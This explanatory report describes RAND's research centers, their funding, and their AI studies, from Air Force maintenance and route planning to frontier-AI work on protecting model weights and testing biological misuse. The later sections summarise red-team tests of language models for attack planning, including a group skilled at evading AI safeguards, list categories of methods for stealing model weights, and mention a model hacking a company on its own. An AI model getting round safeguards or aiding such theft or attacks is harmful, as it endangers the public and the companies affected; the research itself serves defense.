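# RAND Project AIR FORCE and RAND's wider research on AI and frontier-AI security

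## How RAND's research centers are organized, sponsored and funded

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization with headquarters in Santa Monica, California, and about 2,000 employees. Its researchers study public policy for governments, foundations and other clients, on subjects from nuclear strategy to schooling, and in recent years many have turned to artificial intelligence. Some of the AI work comes from Project AIR FORCE (PAF), the research center for the US Department of the Air Force, which covers both the Air Force and the Space Force. Some comes from the National Defense Research Institute (NDRI), which serves the Pentagon's central offices and much of the rest of the military. Work on the security of the most capable AI models comes from the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which relies heavily on donors. The three centers share a president and often share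 researchers, but they differ in who funds them and who chooses their research questions.

### From Project RAND to four federal centers

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946 with the Douglas Aircraft Company to keep civilian scientists working on long-range military problems after World War II. The name was short for "research and development". In 1948 the project left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation. Project AIR FORCE, which the corporation runs, is the direct continuation of the 1946 project.

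Early RAND had unusual freedom. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, the interviewer, Schneider, likened the original arrangement to a blank check from the Air Force and said that RAND researchers at the time published on geometry. Matheny agreed that RAND is now more constrained as a share of its budget, but thought it had at least as much unconstrained money as before in absolute terms, thanks to foundations and a few ambitious government clients.

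RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a body that an outside organization operates under a long-term agreement to meet a government sponsor's research needs. RAND's four are PAF, NDRI, a center for the Department of Homeland Security, and the Arroyo Center, which has worked for the Army since 1982. All four produce only studies and analysis. The Air Force has other FFRDCs for engineering and laboratory work.

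### What an FFRDC may and may not do

Federal purchasing rules (48 CFR 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*) let an agency use a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for a special long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center's researchers get more access than ordinary contractors to government employees, facilities and data, including data that is sensitive or belongs to a private supplier. In return, the center must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It should not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It may work for clients other than the sponsor only where the law allows and the private sector cannot do the work.

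The rule also lets a parent organization run an FFRDC as an identifiable separate unit, which is how RAND can have four of them alongside its other work. Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, an FFRDC may not compete with outside firms for federal work, except to run an FFRDC. That ban need not extend to the parent's other operations, so RAND can run PAF for the Air Force while a different division accepts philanthropic money for research that no agency requested.

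Each sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor has to review the center before renewing it. As part of that review, the sponsor assesses whether the center has remained objective and independent. This is somewhat awkward, because the center is supposed to be independent of the sponsor that reviews it.

These rules are being rewritten. Since February 1, 2026, under the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, military contracting officers have had to use a shorter text in place of the codified one. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, is almost the same in substance for a center such as PAF, keeping the special access, the duties of independence and disclosure, the five-year limit and the exemption for parent organizations. It is, if anything, stricter on competition, because it forbids FFRDCs to use their access to compete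 with private firms, where the older rule states only that the government does not intend them to. In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), formally began turning the overhaul into permanent regulation. PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* gives October 19, 2026 as the deadline for comments on the part that includes FFRDCs. The Pentagon's instruction remains in force until permanent rules incorporate it or the department withdraws it.

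### How an Air Force question becomes a report

PAF's main agenda follows a yearly calendar, according to RAND's *Work with Us*. In January, the Air Force Secretary's Office of Studies, Analyses, and Assessments asks for topics from across the department. Commands pass the request on to their own people. For example, Air Education and Training Command's *RAND offers chance to shape future mission readiness* invited suggestions by January 21, 2025. The Secretary's office then vets and ranks the suggestions. A steering group approves the research plan in June, and projects start on October 1, when the federal fiscal year begins.

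The Vice Chiefs of the Air Force and the Space Force now chair the steering group together. The Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff was the only chair when the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) described the process, because the Space Force did not yet exist. A general officer or a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civilians, must also sponsor each project and stay involved while the work goes on.

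An approved project goes to one of four programs, currently called Strategy and Doctrine; Force Modernization and Employment; Resource Management; and Workforce, Development, and Health. In 2019, when the workforce program was called Manpower, Personnel and Training, the Air Force planned to divide the fiscal year 2020 money almost evenly, with about $8.3 million for each program and another $1.9 million for work across programs and quick help to senior leaders. None of the four is an AI program, and questions about AI come up in work on aircraft, maintenance, personnel or strategy.

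In one 2026 order listed by HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, the Air Force commissioned PAF to study the value of enabling collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, to work with other forces. It gave RAND the order without competition and pays RAND's costs but no fee. HigherGov estimates that the work requires six full-time staff.

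Officials who cannot wait for the January round can buy an "add-on" project at any time of year. The sponsor pays from its own budget, agrees on a project description and cost with PAF, and sends the package to the Secretary's office for approval. RAND advises sponsors to come early in the fiscal year because there is an annual ceiling on how much research PAF may do as an FFRDC. The add-on route probably matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a core project begins some nine months after the call for topics, and by then the AI systems that prompted the question may be out of date.

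When a study is done, its results circulate inside the Pentagon and go to the Defense Technical Information Center, a repository open to qualified people in government and industry. A report needs separate clearance before it can be released to the general public, and some work is never released. Matheny told Schneider that much of RAND's war gaming ends up highly classified. The published studies therefore show only part of what PAF and NDRI do on AI.

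According to Matheny, the sponsor decides the research question, but RAND controls the results. RAND staff object to questions they think are badly framed, and Matheny guessed that they persuade the sponsor "maybe a third of the time". His estimate is rough, and he has an interest in RAND's reputation for independence. Even by that estimate, the sponsor's framing usually stands when staff object.

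### How NDRI and CAST differ

NDRI works under the same federal rules as PAF but has a much more varied set of clients. RAND lists NDRI's clients as the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies, the Navy and the Marine Corps. NDRI's subjects include international security, intelligence methods, information systems and weapons purchasing. The Pentagon bodies that paid for RAND research in fiscal year 2025 included the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI, and the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. A question about AI that affects every service, or none in particular, fits more easily at NDRI than at PAF, where a senior official of the Air Force department has to want the research.

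CAST is part of Global and Emerging Risks, a newer RAND division, and is not an FFRDC. RAND says much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". Its staff can start with a danger they think governments have neglected and look for an audience for the work later. They study how to protect advanced AI systems from theft and misuse, how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, how much computing power the best models need, and what laws might follow. They also study "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules, which has little to do with AI. One project aims to build AI analysts that would carry out the center's research.

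Researchers in the division choose much, but not all, of what they study, and they still need funding for the questions they choose. RAND lists Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn among the division's supporters. A donor who funds a center on AI security has already decided much of what it will study before any researcher proposes a project, but has less control than a steering group that approves each study individually.

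### One pool of researchers

RAND's centers share researchers. Matheny described the system to Schneider as a matrix in which research departments hire and mentor people, while research divisions run the projects. Researchers compete for places on project teams in what Matheny called an "internal labor market". Someone who leads one study may work under a former subordinate on the next. An economist who joined RAND to study American jobs might move to a project on China's aging population because a colleague's work looked interesting.

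CAST likewise recruits researchers from across RAND and students from RAND's graduate school, so it is common for one person to be credited on both an Air Force report and a donor-funded paper about AI. This overlap alone is weak evidence that one center is steering another, since RAND would show the same pattern in health or education. However, researchers can carry expertise and assumptions between centers even when the sponsors have no contact with each other.

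Donor funding has also given some people at RAND much more freedom in how they use their time than most researchers who depend on sponsored projects have. In 2023 RAND was recruiting for a new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, whose fellows could choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time. The other 20 percent went to policy analysis for officials.

### Matheny and the new division

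Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, after leading White House policy on technology and national security. Before that, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank focused on AI.

According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from Matheny's first summer in the job, Matheny was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had built the polio virus in a test tube. The news led Matheny to study the risks of biotechnology, and then to national security. In the profile, Matheny's priorities were the governance of dangerous technologies, the competition between democracies and autocracies, inequality and other domestic problems, and "Truth Decay", RAND's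 term for the shrinking role of facts in public life. The example given of a dangerous technology was that a new virus cost about $100,000 to synthesize while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, and nobody knew how to close the gap. Matheny also wanted RAND to understand China as deeply as it had once understood the Soviet Union.

Global and Emerging Risks follows those priorities fairly closely. The division includes CAST, a China center, a center on American grand strategy, a forecasting group and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work). The division existed by September 2024, when a paper by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues named both it and the Technology and Security Policy Center. That center and the Meselson Center were the division's first two, and CAST succeeded them. CAST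 was in place by March 12, 2026, when RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) listed it among the division's centers. Chorev, the new head, had joined a year earlier as deputy director.

RAND kept its older divisions alongside this one. RAND's *Leadership* lists the division's director as a vice president, along with the heads of PAF and the National Security Research Division, which includes NDRI.

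### Where the money comes from

RAND took in $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, not counting money it passed on to subcontractors or spent on research of its own choosing. The breakdown below is from RAND's *How We're Funded*, with shares calculated from its figures.

| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central Pentagon offices and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17.5% |
| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15.5% |
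| Contributions | 59.2 | 12.6% |
| Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12.4% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 11.9% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10.0% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 6.9% |
| All other sources | 62.5 | 13.3% |

RAND remains mostly a government contractor, with about 71 percent of this revenue coming from federal agencies. The department that created it now supplies less than an eighth of the revenue, slightly less than contributions do. Contributions and foundation money together total $91.4 million, or 19.5 percent.

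RAND's accounts sort that $91.4 million by who gave it, so they do not show how much reaches CAST. The total should not be treated as the budget for frontier AI, because RAND's larger grantmakers include the California Health Care Foundation, the Education Endowment Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation for Parkinson's Research, none of which is an obvious funder of AI security.

They also don't show how far the balance has shifted under Matheny. Schneider put annual revenue at over $350 million in 2023, which would imply growth of up to a third by 2025. But that figure comes from a year into Matheny's tenure and may count subcontracts differently.

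PAF's own line in the Air Force budget was $33.1 million in fiscal year 2018, four years before Matheny arrived. For 2024 the Air Force requested $38.4 million, according to HigherGov's *RAND Project Air Force*. In 2019 the Air Force had forecast $38.0 million for 2024, after planning small increases that it attributed to inflation. PAF's core budget has thus stayed close to the path the Air Force set before RAND had a new president or a new division.

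That budget line is well below the $55.7 million of Air Force revenue in RAND's accounts. The two figures are for different years, and one is a request while the other is income. Add-on projects, which sponsors pay for from other budgets, probably account for much of the gap, and some of the revenue may be for work outside PAF.

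## Two defense studies of AI, for the Air Force and for the Pentagon

The Air Force asked PAF to consider what AI cannot do in war. PAF published its answer in 2024 as a five-volume series, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, with a summary and separate studies of cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning. In December 2018, NDRI had taken on the broader question of how well placed the whole Defense Department was to adopt AI, for the Pentagon's central AI office. Several researchers worked for both centers, but the two clients received very different kinds of advice.

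PAF chose its four subjects partly to highlight different kinds of limits, so the series is a poor guide to how often AI succeeds in the Air Force. In the wargames volume, Geist, Frank and Menthe (2024) assess AI's limits and where future investment might be worthwhile. The other three volumes are based on datasets or simulations.

### Security data that go out of date

Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied distributional shift in two common security tasks, spotting intruders on a network and identifying malware. Distributional shift occurs when the data an AI system meets in use differ noticeably from the data used to train and test it. For example, a program might learn what normal traffic looks like in an office where everyone works from nine to five. If the office then moved half its staff to night shifts, the program could flag hundreds of ordinary logins as break-ins.

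Standard datasets for both tasks show this kind of shift, though how easily an analyst can detect it depends on the dataset. Steier and colleagues recommend that anyone using AI for cybersecurity divide the data into segments and check how performance changes from one to another. The rate of decay can then be used to estimate how long the system will last before it needs complete retraining. In a hypothetical case, a system that catches 95 percent of intrusions at first and loses two percentage points a month would fall to 85 percent after five months, and would then need retraining if that was the lowest rate its owner would accept.

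They also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements directly. If *F*(*x*) is the share of measurements at or below *x*, the test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

If 80 percent of last year's connections carried at most 1,000 bytes and only 50 percent of this year's do, *D* is at least 0.3. With enough data, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that the traffic has changed, but not that the AI now performs worse, so an analyst also needs the segment test.

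Collecting more data does not easily solve the problem, because if only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits performance. Steier and colleagues aimed their advice mainly at headquarters and other large organizations that have the staff and computing power to update their systems regularly.

### Spare parts for the A-10C

When an Air Force flying unit deploys, it takes a kit of spare parts meant to last 30 days. Packing too many parts is expensive, and packing too few can ground aircraft. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) built several machine-learning models to predict which parts would fail and compared them with the Air Force's existing software, using historical data for the A-10C attack jet.

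The existing software dates from the 1970s, according to an extract from the study in *Aerospace & Defense Technology* (2024). It assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. If a part fails λ times on average in 30 days, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

*P*(*k*) = λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!

A part that fails twice on average has about a 5 percent chance of failing five or more times. With two spares in stock, the expected shortage is 0.54 parts. A third spare cuts it to 0.22 and a fourth to 0.08, so each extra spare helps less than the one before. The software estimates how many aircraft the expected shortages would ground, then ranks possible purchases by how many aircraft they would keep available for a given budget.

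Zhang and colleagues found that this method predicted failures poorly for many parts. The AI model predicted them better, which made it much more cost effective. But updating the old method with data brought it quite close to the AI model. Much of the benefit seems to come from making better use of maintenance records, which the Air Force could do without AI.

A large part of the difficulty was getting those records, which the researchers had to extract by hand through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean. They concluded that AI would be practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force built a better way to get data out of its maintenance systems. They also advised using AI only to predict failures, leaving the older software to decide which depot should send which part to which base. Splitting the failure records among many bases would leave too few examples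 for an algorithm to learn from.

A kit based on peacetime flying may also be unsuitable for war. AI was poor at predicting failures in parts that very rarely fail, and some of these parts may fail more often in combat. For such parts, the researchers suggested training the model to err toward overestimating, so that a unit would carry too many spares rather than too few.

### Planning a route past air defenses

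Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) used RAND's own simulation software to test AI on a common Air Force problem, planning how a group of aircraft should enter defended airspace. Their AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favor actions that lead to higher total rewards. They compared it with operations research, which uses mathematical optimization to find the best answer to a precisely stated problem.

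Suppose a program flying a simulated drone gains 10 points for reaching its target, loses 1 for each minute of flight and loses 100 if a missile hits the drone. The direct route takes five minutes and has a one-in-five chance of a hit, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 5 = −17. A safe detour takes 12 minutes and scores 10 − 12 = −2. After enough attempts, the program should settle on the detour. If the designer cuts the penalty for a hit to 10 points, the direct route's expected score rises to 1, and the program learns to take that route despite the missiles.

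Scholl and colleagues therefore wanted the Air Force to train AI specialists who also understand mission planning. A programmer without that background might not recognize undesirable behavior or know what rewards would prevent it.

In the researchers' tests, AI typically did worse than optimization, which did not surprise them because optimization is designed for well-defined problems. But an optimized route is planned for fixed conditions, and enemy missile launchers can appear after takeoff. Reinforcement learning coped better with such changes and could offer a new route in seconds rather than minutes. The researchers recommended reinforcement learning for uncrewed aircraft, with human operators judging the routes. Even a mediocre route could give the operators time to plan a better one with their usual methods.

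### Earlier work on planning and command

RAND researchers had tried reinforcement learning for air missions before. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected learning algorithms to a standard Pentagon combat simulator and trained them on highly simplified attacks against air defenses. The simulated strike aircraft learned to take advantage of jammers and decoys, but training was inefficient, and programs sometimes lost what they had learned. Real missions could not easily supply the training data instead, because pilots had flown very few against air defenses and nearly all had succeeded, which left almost no failures for an algorithm to learn from.

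In 2019, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked PAF a more general question about which kinds of AI suit which parts of military command. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) listed the features of command problems and the capabilities of AI systems, then asked an expert panel which capabilities each feature required. A problem with little data, for example, needs a system that learns from few examples. They tried the method on planning air attacks, managing sensors and recovering stranded personnel. They found that command is very different from the games in which AI had beaten human champions. Walsh and colleagues argue that game-playing programs exploit regularities that both nature and the enemy disrupt in war. They recommended combining several kinds of AI and building test environments that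 resemble real command work.

PAF briefed the Air Force on this work in March 2020, but the public report did not appear until July 2021, a long delay for a fast-moving subject.

### The 2019 study of the Pentagon's readiness

Congress prompted the NDRI study with a 2018 defense law that required the Pentagon's senior AI official to report on advances in AI and on how competitive the department was in it. That December, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked NDRI for an independent assessment. He directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI across the department. NDRI conducted the study through its Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019).

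The team asked how well the Pentagon could build or buy AI, test it, put it into use and maintain it on a large scale. It conducted 102 interviews, 59 of them in the Pentagon, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. It also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the Pentagon's AI spending in an annex that is not public. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) explain in a later summary that they did not try to assess which technologies the department should pursue or how it compared with other countries.

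They assessed the department on six dimensions, and found it "significantly challenged" on all of them.

| Dimension | Main problems in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Organization | The AI strategy had no baselines or measures of progress. JAIC lacked the visibility, authority and resources for its job. |
| Advancement (research and testing) and adoption (purchase and use) | Testing methods could not ensure that AI was safe and worked properly, especially where failure could endanger people. |
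| Innovation | Pentagon practices may have discouraged new ideas inside the department and kept out those from elsewhere. |
| Data | Data were often missing, or were hard to trace, understand, obtain and combine. |
| Talent | The department had no clear way to develop AI specialists or keep track of them. |

Tarraf and colleagues also estimated how long the Pentagon would need to deploy AI widely if it invested steadily from 2019. They expected office uses, such as managing health records, to take up to five years. Most systems that support missions, such as software for analyzing drone video, would take five to ten years. Most AI in weapons and other front-line systems would take more than ten years, because it must work quickly in an environment the operator does not control, often with little computing power, and its failures can kill people. These estimates were rules of thumb, and they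 expected some applications to take less time.

The first of the study's 11 recommendations was to give the Pentagon's AI organizations authority and resources that matched their task. The researchers offered two ways to do this, one of which would probably have needed help from Congress. They also recommended that JAIC and the military services write five-year plans with measurable goals, that JAIC lead regular reviews of AI spending, and that every AI project have a budget for testing. Other recommendations included sharing some military data with outside researchers and making it easier for AI specialists to move in and out of the department.

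### How the client shaped the advice

The Air Force operates aircraft and networks, so PAF's researchers could recommend a particular statistical test or a change to the software that stocks A-10C kits. JAIC had to persuade other parts of the Pentagon to cooperate, and NDRI advised it mostly on authority, budgets and plans, with little on which algorithm to use.

The finding that JAIC needed more power and money also suited the office that had commissioned the study. The finding may still be right, and the researchers also told JAIC that it needed a proper plan. But findings that later work supports deserve more weight. The clearest example is NDRI's 2019 finding that Pentagon data were hard to obtain and use. PAF's maintenance researchers had the same problem when they tried to extract records for a single aircraft type.

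PAF's results also went beyond the Air Force's question, which was about AI's limits. The maintenance study found that AI outperformed the method already in use and recommended extending the experiments to all aircraft.

### Researchers who worked for both centers

At least three of the NDRI study's 24 authors also wrote PAF reports on AI. Edward Geist and Jasmin Léveillé co-wrote the 2021 command study, and Geist led the wargames volume. Kristin Warren was the first author of a 2025 PAF report on intelligence analysis.

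The acknowledgments in the two centers' reports show further ties. Tarraf and colleagues thank PAF's leaders for introducing them to Air Force officials. Those leaders included James Chow, who now heads PAF, according to RAND. Walsh and colleagues thank Brien Alkire and Abbie Tingstad, who both worked on the NDRI study. The Army's research center also helped NDRI with introductions, as one would expect since RAND's centers share staff.

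Anu Narayanan, who became head of the division that includes NDRI in May 2026, was previously acting associate director of PAF's Resource Management program (RAND, 2026). Narayanan had also held a post at the Army center and was the division's associate director for two years before becoming its acting head in February, so it would be misleading to call this a move from PAF to NDRI. The selected works in RAND's *Anu Narayanan* include several Air Force studies, but they concern electric power, natural hazards and military bases rather than AI.

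### Which limits are likely to last

Some of the weaknesses reported in these studies were specific to the AI of the time. In 2019 Tarraf and colleagues described algorithms that needed large labeled datasets and usually worked only on the task they were designed for. General-purpose models have since made that a poor description of the field. The training collapses of 2020 and the weak route planning of 2024 were results for particular algorithms in particular simulations, so they are not good evidence of what current systems can do. Scholl and colleagues also reported that connecting simulators to AI software took significant work, which AI that writes code has probably reduced.

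The shortage of wartime data is harder to fix. An improved model may generalize better from peacetime records or simulations, but the Air Force would still have few real cases for checking the model's predictions before a war. Regular retraining would help once fighting began, but by then units would already have deployed with their first kits.

Enemies will also keep adapting. If an air defense commander works out which routes an AI planner tends to produce, the commander can move missiles to cover them. Retraining the planner faster helps, but the enemy can respond again, perhaps with AI of its own.

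Distributional shift is likely to persist for a similar reason, since much of it lies in the data. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares language models with older methods on network traffic from an Australian and a Canadian research center. The two datasets share almost no attack types. Before training any model, the researchers found traffic counts in the Canadian data that were too large for the number format used in the Australian data. A newer model might handle such differences better, but it would not remove them.

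### PAF's AI work since 2024

PAF's more recent work focuses more on how the Air Force should introduce AI than on whether AI can do a task. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) examined what the Air Force and Space Force would need over the next decade to combine different kinds of intelligence and find, locate and track targets. It advised starting with tools that fit into analysts' existing routines, because people were tired of learning new software. These tools could also prepare the services for more disruptive AI later. The study also recommended that analysts learn what an AI system's training data leave out, so that they can anticipate its mistakes.

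Warren and colleagues still saw a role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people. They warned that analysts could lose their skills as they came to rely on AI, and suggested building datasets for training people as well as machines.

Two other reports deal with AI for space domain awareness, the tracking of objects and activity in orbit. One covers the development of two AI case studies, and the other examines how AI affects mission success. A fourth publication advises civilian and military leaders on strengthening the AI workforce.

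Of the 100 titles shown in RAND's *All Publications* list for PAF in late July 2026, only those four mentioned AI or machine learning. Far more were about personnel matters such as pay, careers, recruitment and training. The count probably understates PAF's interest in AI, since a report on personnel or Chinese drones may discuss AI without naming it in the title. But it fits PAF's structure, which has no program devoted to AI. RAND's AGI center, not PAF, has taken up the broader question of how AI far more capable than today's could change warfare.

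Some PAF work is not cleared for public release. RAND keeps these draft reports, informal papers and project information on a closed portal, which Air Force and Space Force personnel can enter with a government identity card.

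## Frontier-AI research on model theft, biological risk and future war

While PAF tested AI on spare parts and flight routes, researchers in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division studied what hostile people might do with the most capable models. They asked how an AI company could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, and whether a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack. By 2026 the division had also begun studying the future of air combat, which is PAF's own subject.

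### What a thief gains from a model's weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues examined how to protect weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published with donor funding.

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running such a model was far cheaper, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For $1,000, a thief with the weights could have produced at least 150 million words, and no company could have monitored the requests or cut off the thief's access.

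The researchers also thought a model's weights were easier to protect than its other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's basic design, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and most employees who use them never need to read the whole file.

### Matching defenses to attackers

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at such companies. The other 14 were security specialists from government and industry, and specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, breaking into buildings, compromising suppliers and bribing staff. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

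The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Each class has a matching security level. If a method scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the defense against it would first appear at level 4. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the top two classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

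The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system should usually stop | Examples of added defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
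| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for using the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in commercial use; eight layers |

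The limit on outgoing data at level 4 relies on the file's size. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate use.

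The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that level 3 defenses would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether companies needed to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would stop a state. In 2024 no company could test the guess at level 5 because some of the necessary technology did not exist.

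Nevo and colleagues urged companies to start with eight measures, most feasible within about a year. Companies should write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights, gather all copies onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and make it harder to extract weights through the software that uses them. They should also watch for insider threats, build several layers of defense, and hire outside teams to attempt realistic attacks. The eighth measure was confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it. Defenses against the most capable states might take five years to develop and install.

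Several people with a stake in the subject helped with the study. Lahav worked at Pattern Labs and, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, is now chief executive of the security firm Irregular. The acknowledgments list Matheny, who had co-written an interim version in 2023, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), among those who helped with editing, reviewing or strategy. A security firm gains from demanding standards, while the AI companies whose staff gave interviews would have to pay for the defenses and so may prefer cheap ones.

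### How far AI companies have come

By 2024 several AI companies had promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, but they had not set out concrete plans. The levels gave them a way to make such plans. RAND's July 2026 interview with Nevo, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, described the work as setting a standard that many frontier AI labs now use, but did not name the labs.

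Companies can use the levels for planning before they reach the higher ones. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was a personal estimate because labs do not publish their security levels. If it still holds, most labs can stop opportunistic criminals, are still preparing for crime syndicates and disloyal staff, and could not keep out a determined state.

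RAND has since given AI companies and the US government recommendations for data centers that could withstand even the most capable states, according to Nevo.

Attackers are also improving. The 2024 scores reflected what each class of attacker could do at the time, and Nevo and colleagues warned that some scores might change substantially. In the 2026 interview, Nevo noted that a frontier model had just hacked an outside company on its own, and thought that models able to break into an entire business network without a skilled operator could become widely available within a year. A criminal gang with such a model might manage attacks rated feasible only for states in 2024, and the defenses listed for level 3 would no longer be enough.

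### The 2024 test of AI and biological attacks

Someone who steals a model can also run it without its safeguards, including any that limit the information it gives about biology. The biological risk from such a theft depends on how much the model could help an attacker. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested this in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* using red teams, experts who play attackers.

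Twelve three-person teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Judges then scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility.

Teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams with only the internet, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce an overall gap at least as large about 64 percent of the time (*p* = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. No team produced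 a workable plan, DailyAI reported.

With so few teams, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If one of four teams using the same model had an unusually talented member who raised its score by two points, the model's average would rise by half a point, more than twice the overall difference in the study. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to such differences and wanted later tests to involve more researchers and more models. A group skilled at getting around AI safeguards scored highest, but one group's result cannot show whether that skill was the reason.

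Another objection is that RAND barred the teams from using printed material and the dark web, which real attackers could consult. This probably matters less, because having fewer other sources should, if anything, have made the language models more useful. The restriction therefore does not explain why the models failed to help.

Mouton cautioned that later models might close the gap in knowledge that those models could not.

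### Canary and a more worried assessment

By July 2026 Nevo was considerably more worried. Nevo recalled that the models could do very little when RAND began evaluating AI three years earlier. Models can now use cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely, to design and make potentially concerning products without human help. Nevo added that they are getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own.

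CAST tests for such abilities through Canary, an initiative it runs with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Some of these tests use agents, models that can use tools and work through a long task in many steps. A model that answers a single question poorly may still finish the task as an agent, because it can look things up and correct its mistakes. According to Nevo, tests with agents have revealed many abilities that earlier evaluations missed.

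Canary's staff have also advised companies and governments on testing models with public weights. RAND's security levels don't help with these models, since anyone can download the weights. The main chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private.

Nevo's claims are harder to check than the 2024 result because an interview does not include scores or methods. They also describe what AI can do, whereas Mouton and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not. A model may complete a laboratory task without making an attack much easier for someone who already has a trained biologist. But the 2024 study covered only planning, so it could not have detected help with laboratory work. AI could therefore have become more dangerous at the laboratory stage even if it still had little effect on written plans.

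### Four contests in a future war

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, another part of the division, studies how AGI could affect national security. It has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and academics, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania also commissioned papers on competition between the United States and China, published as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

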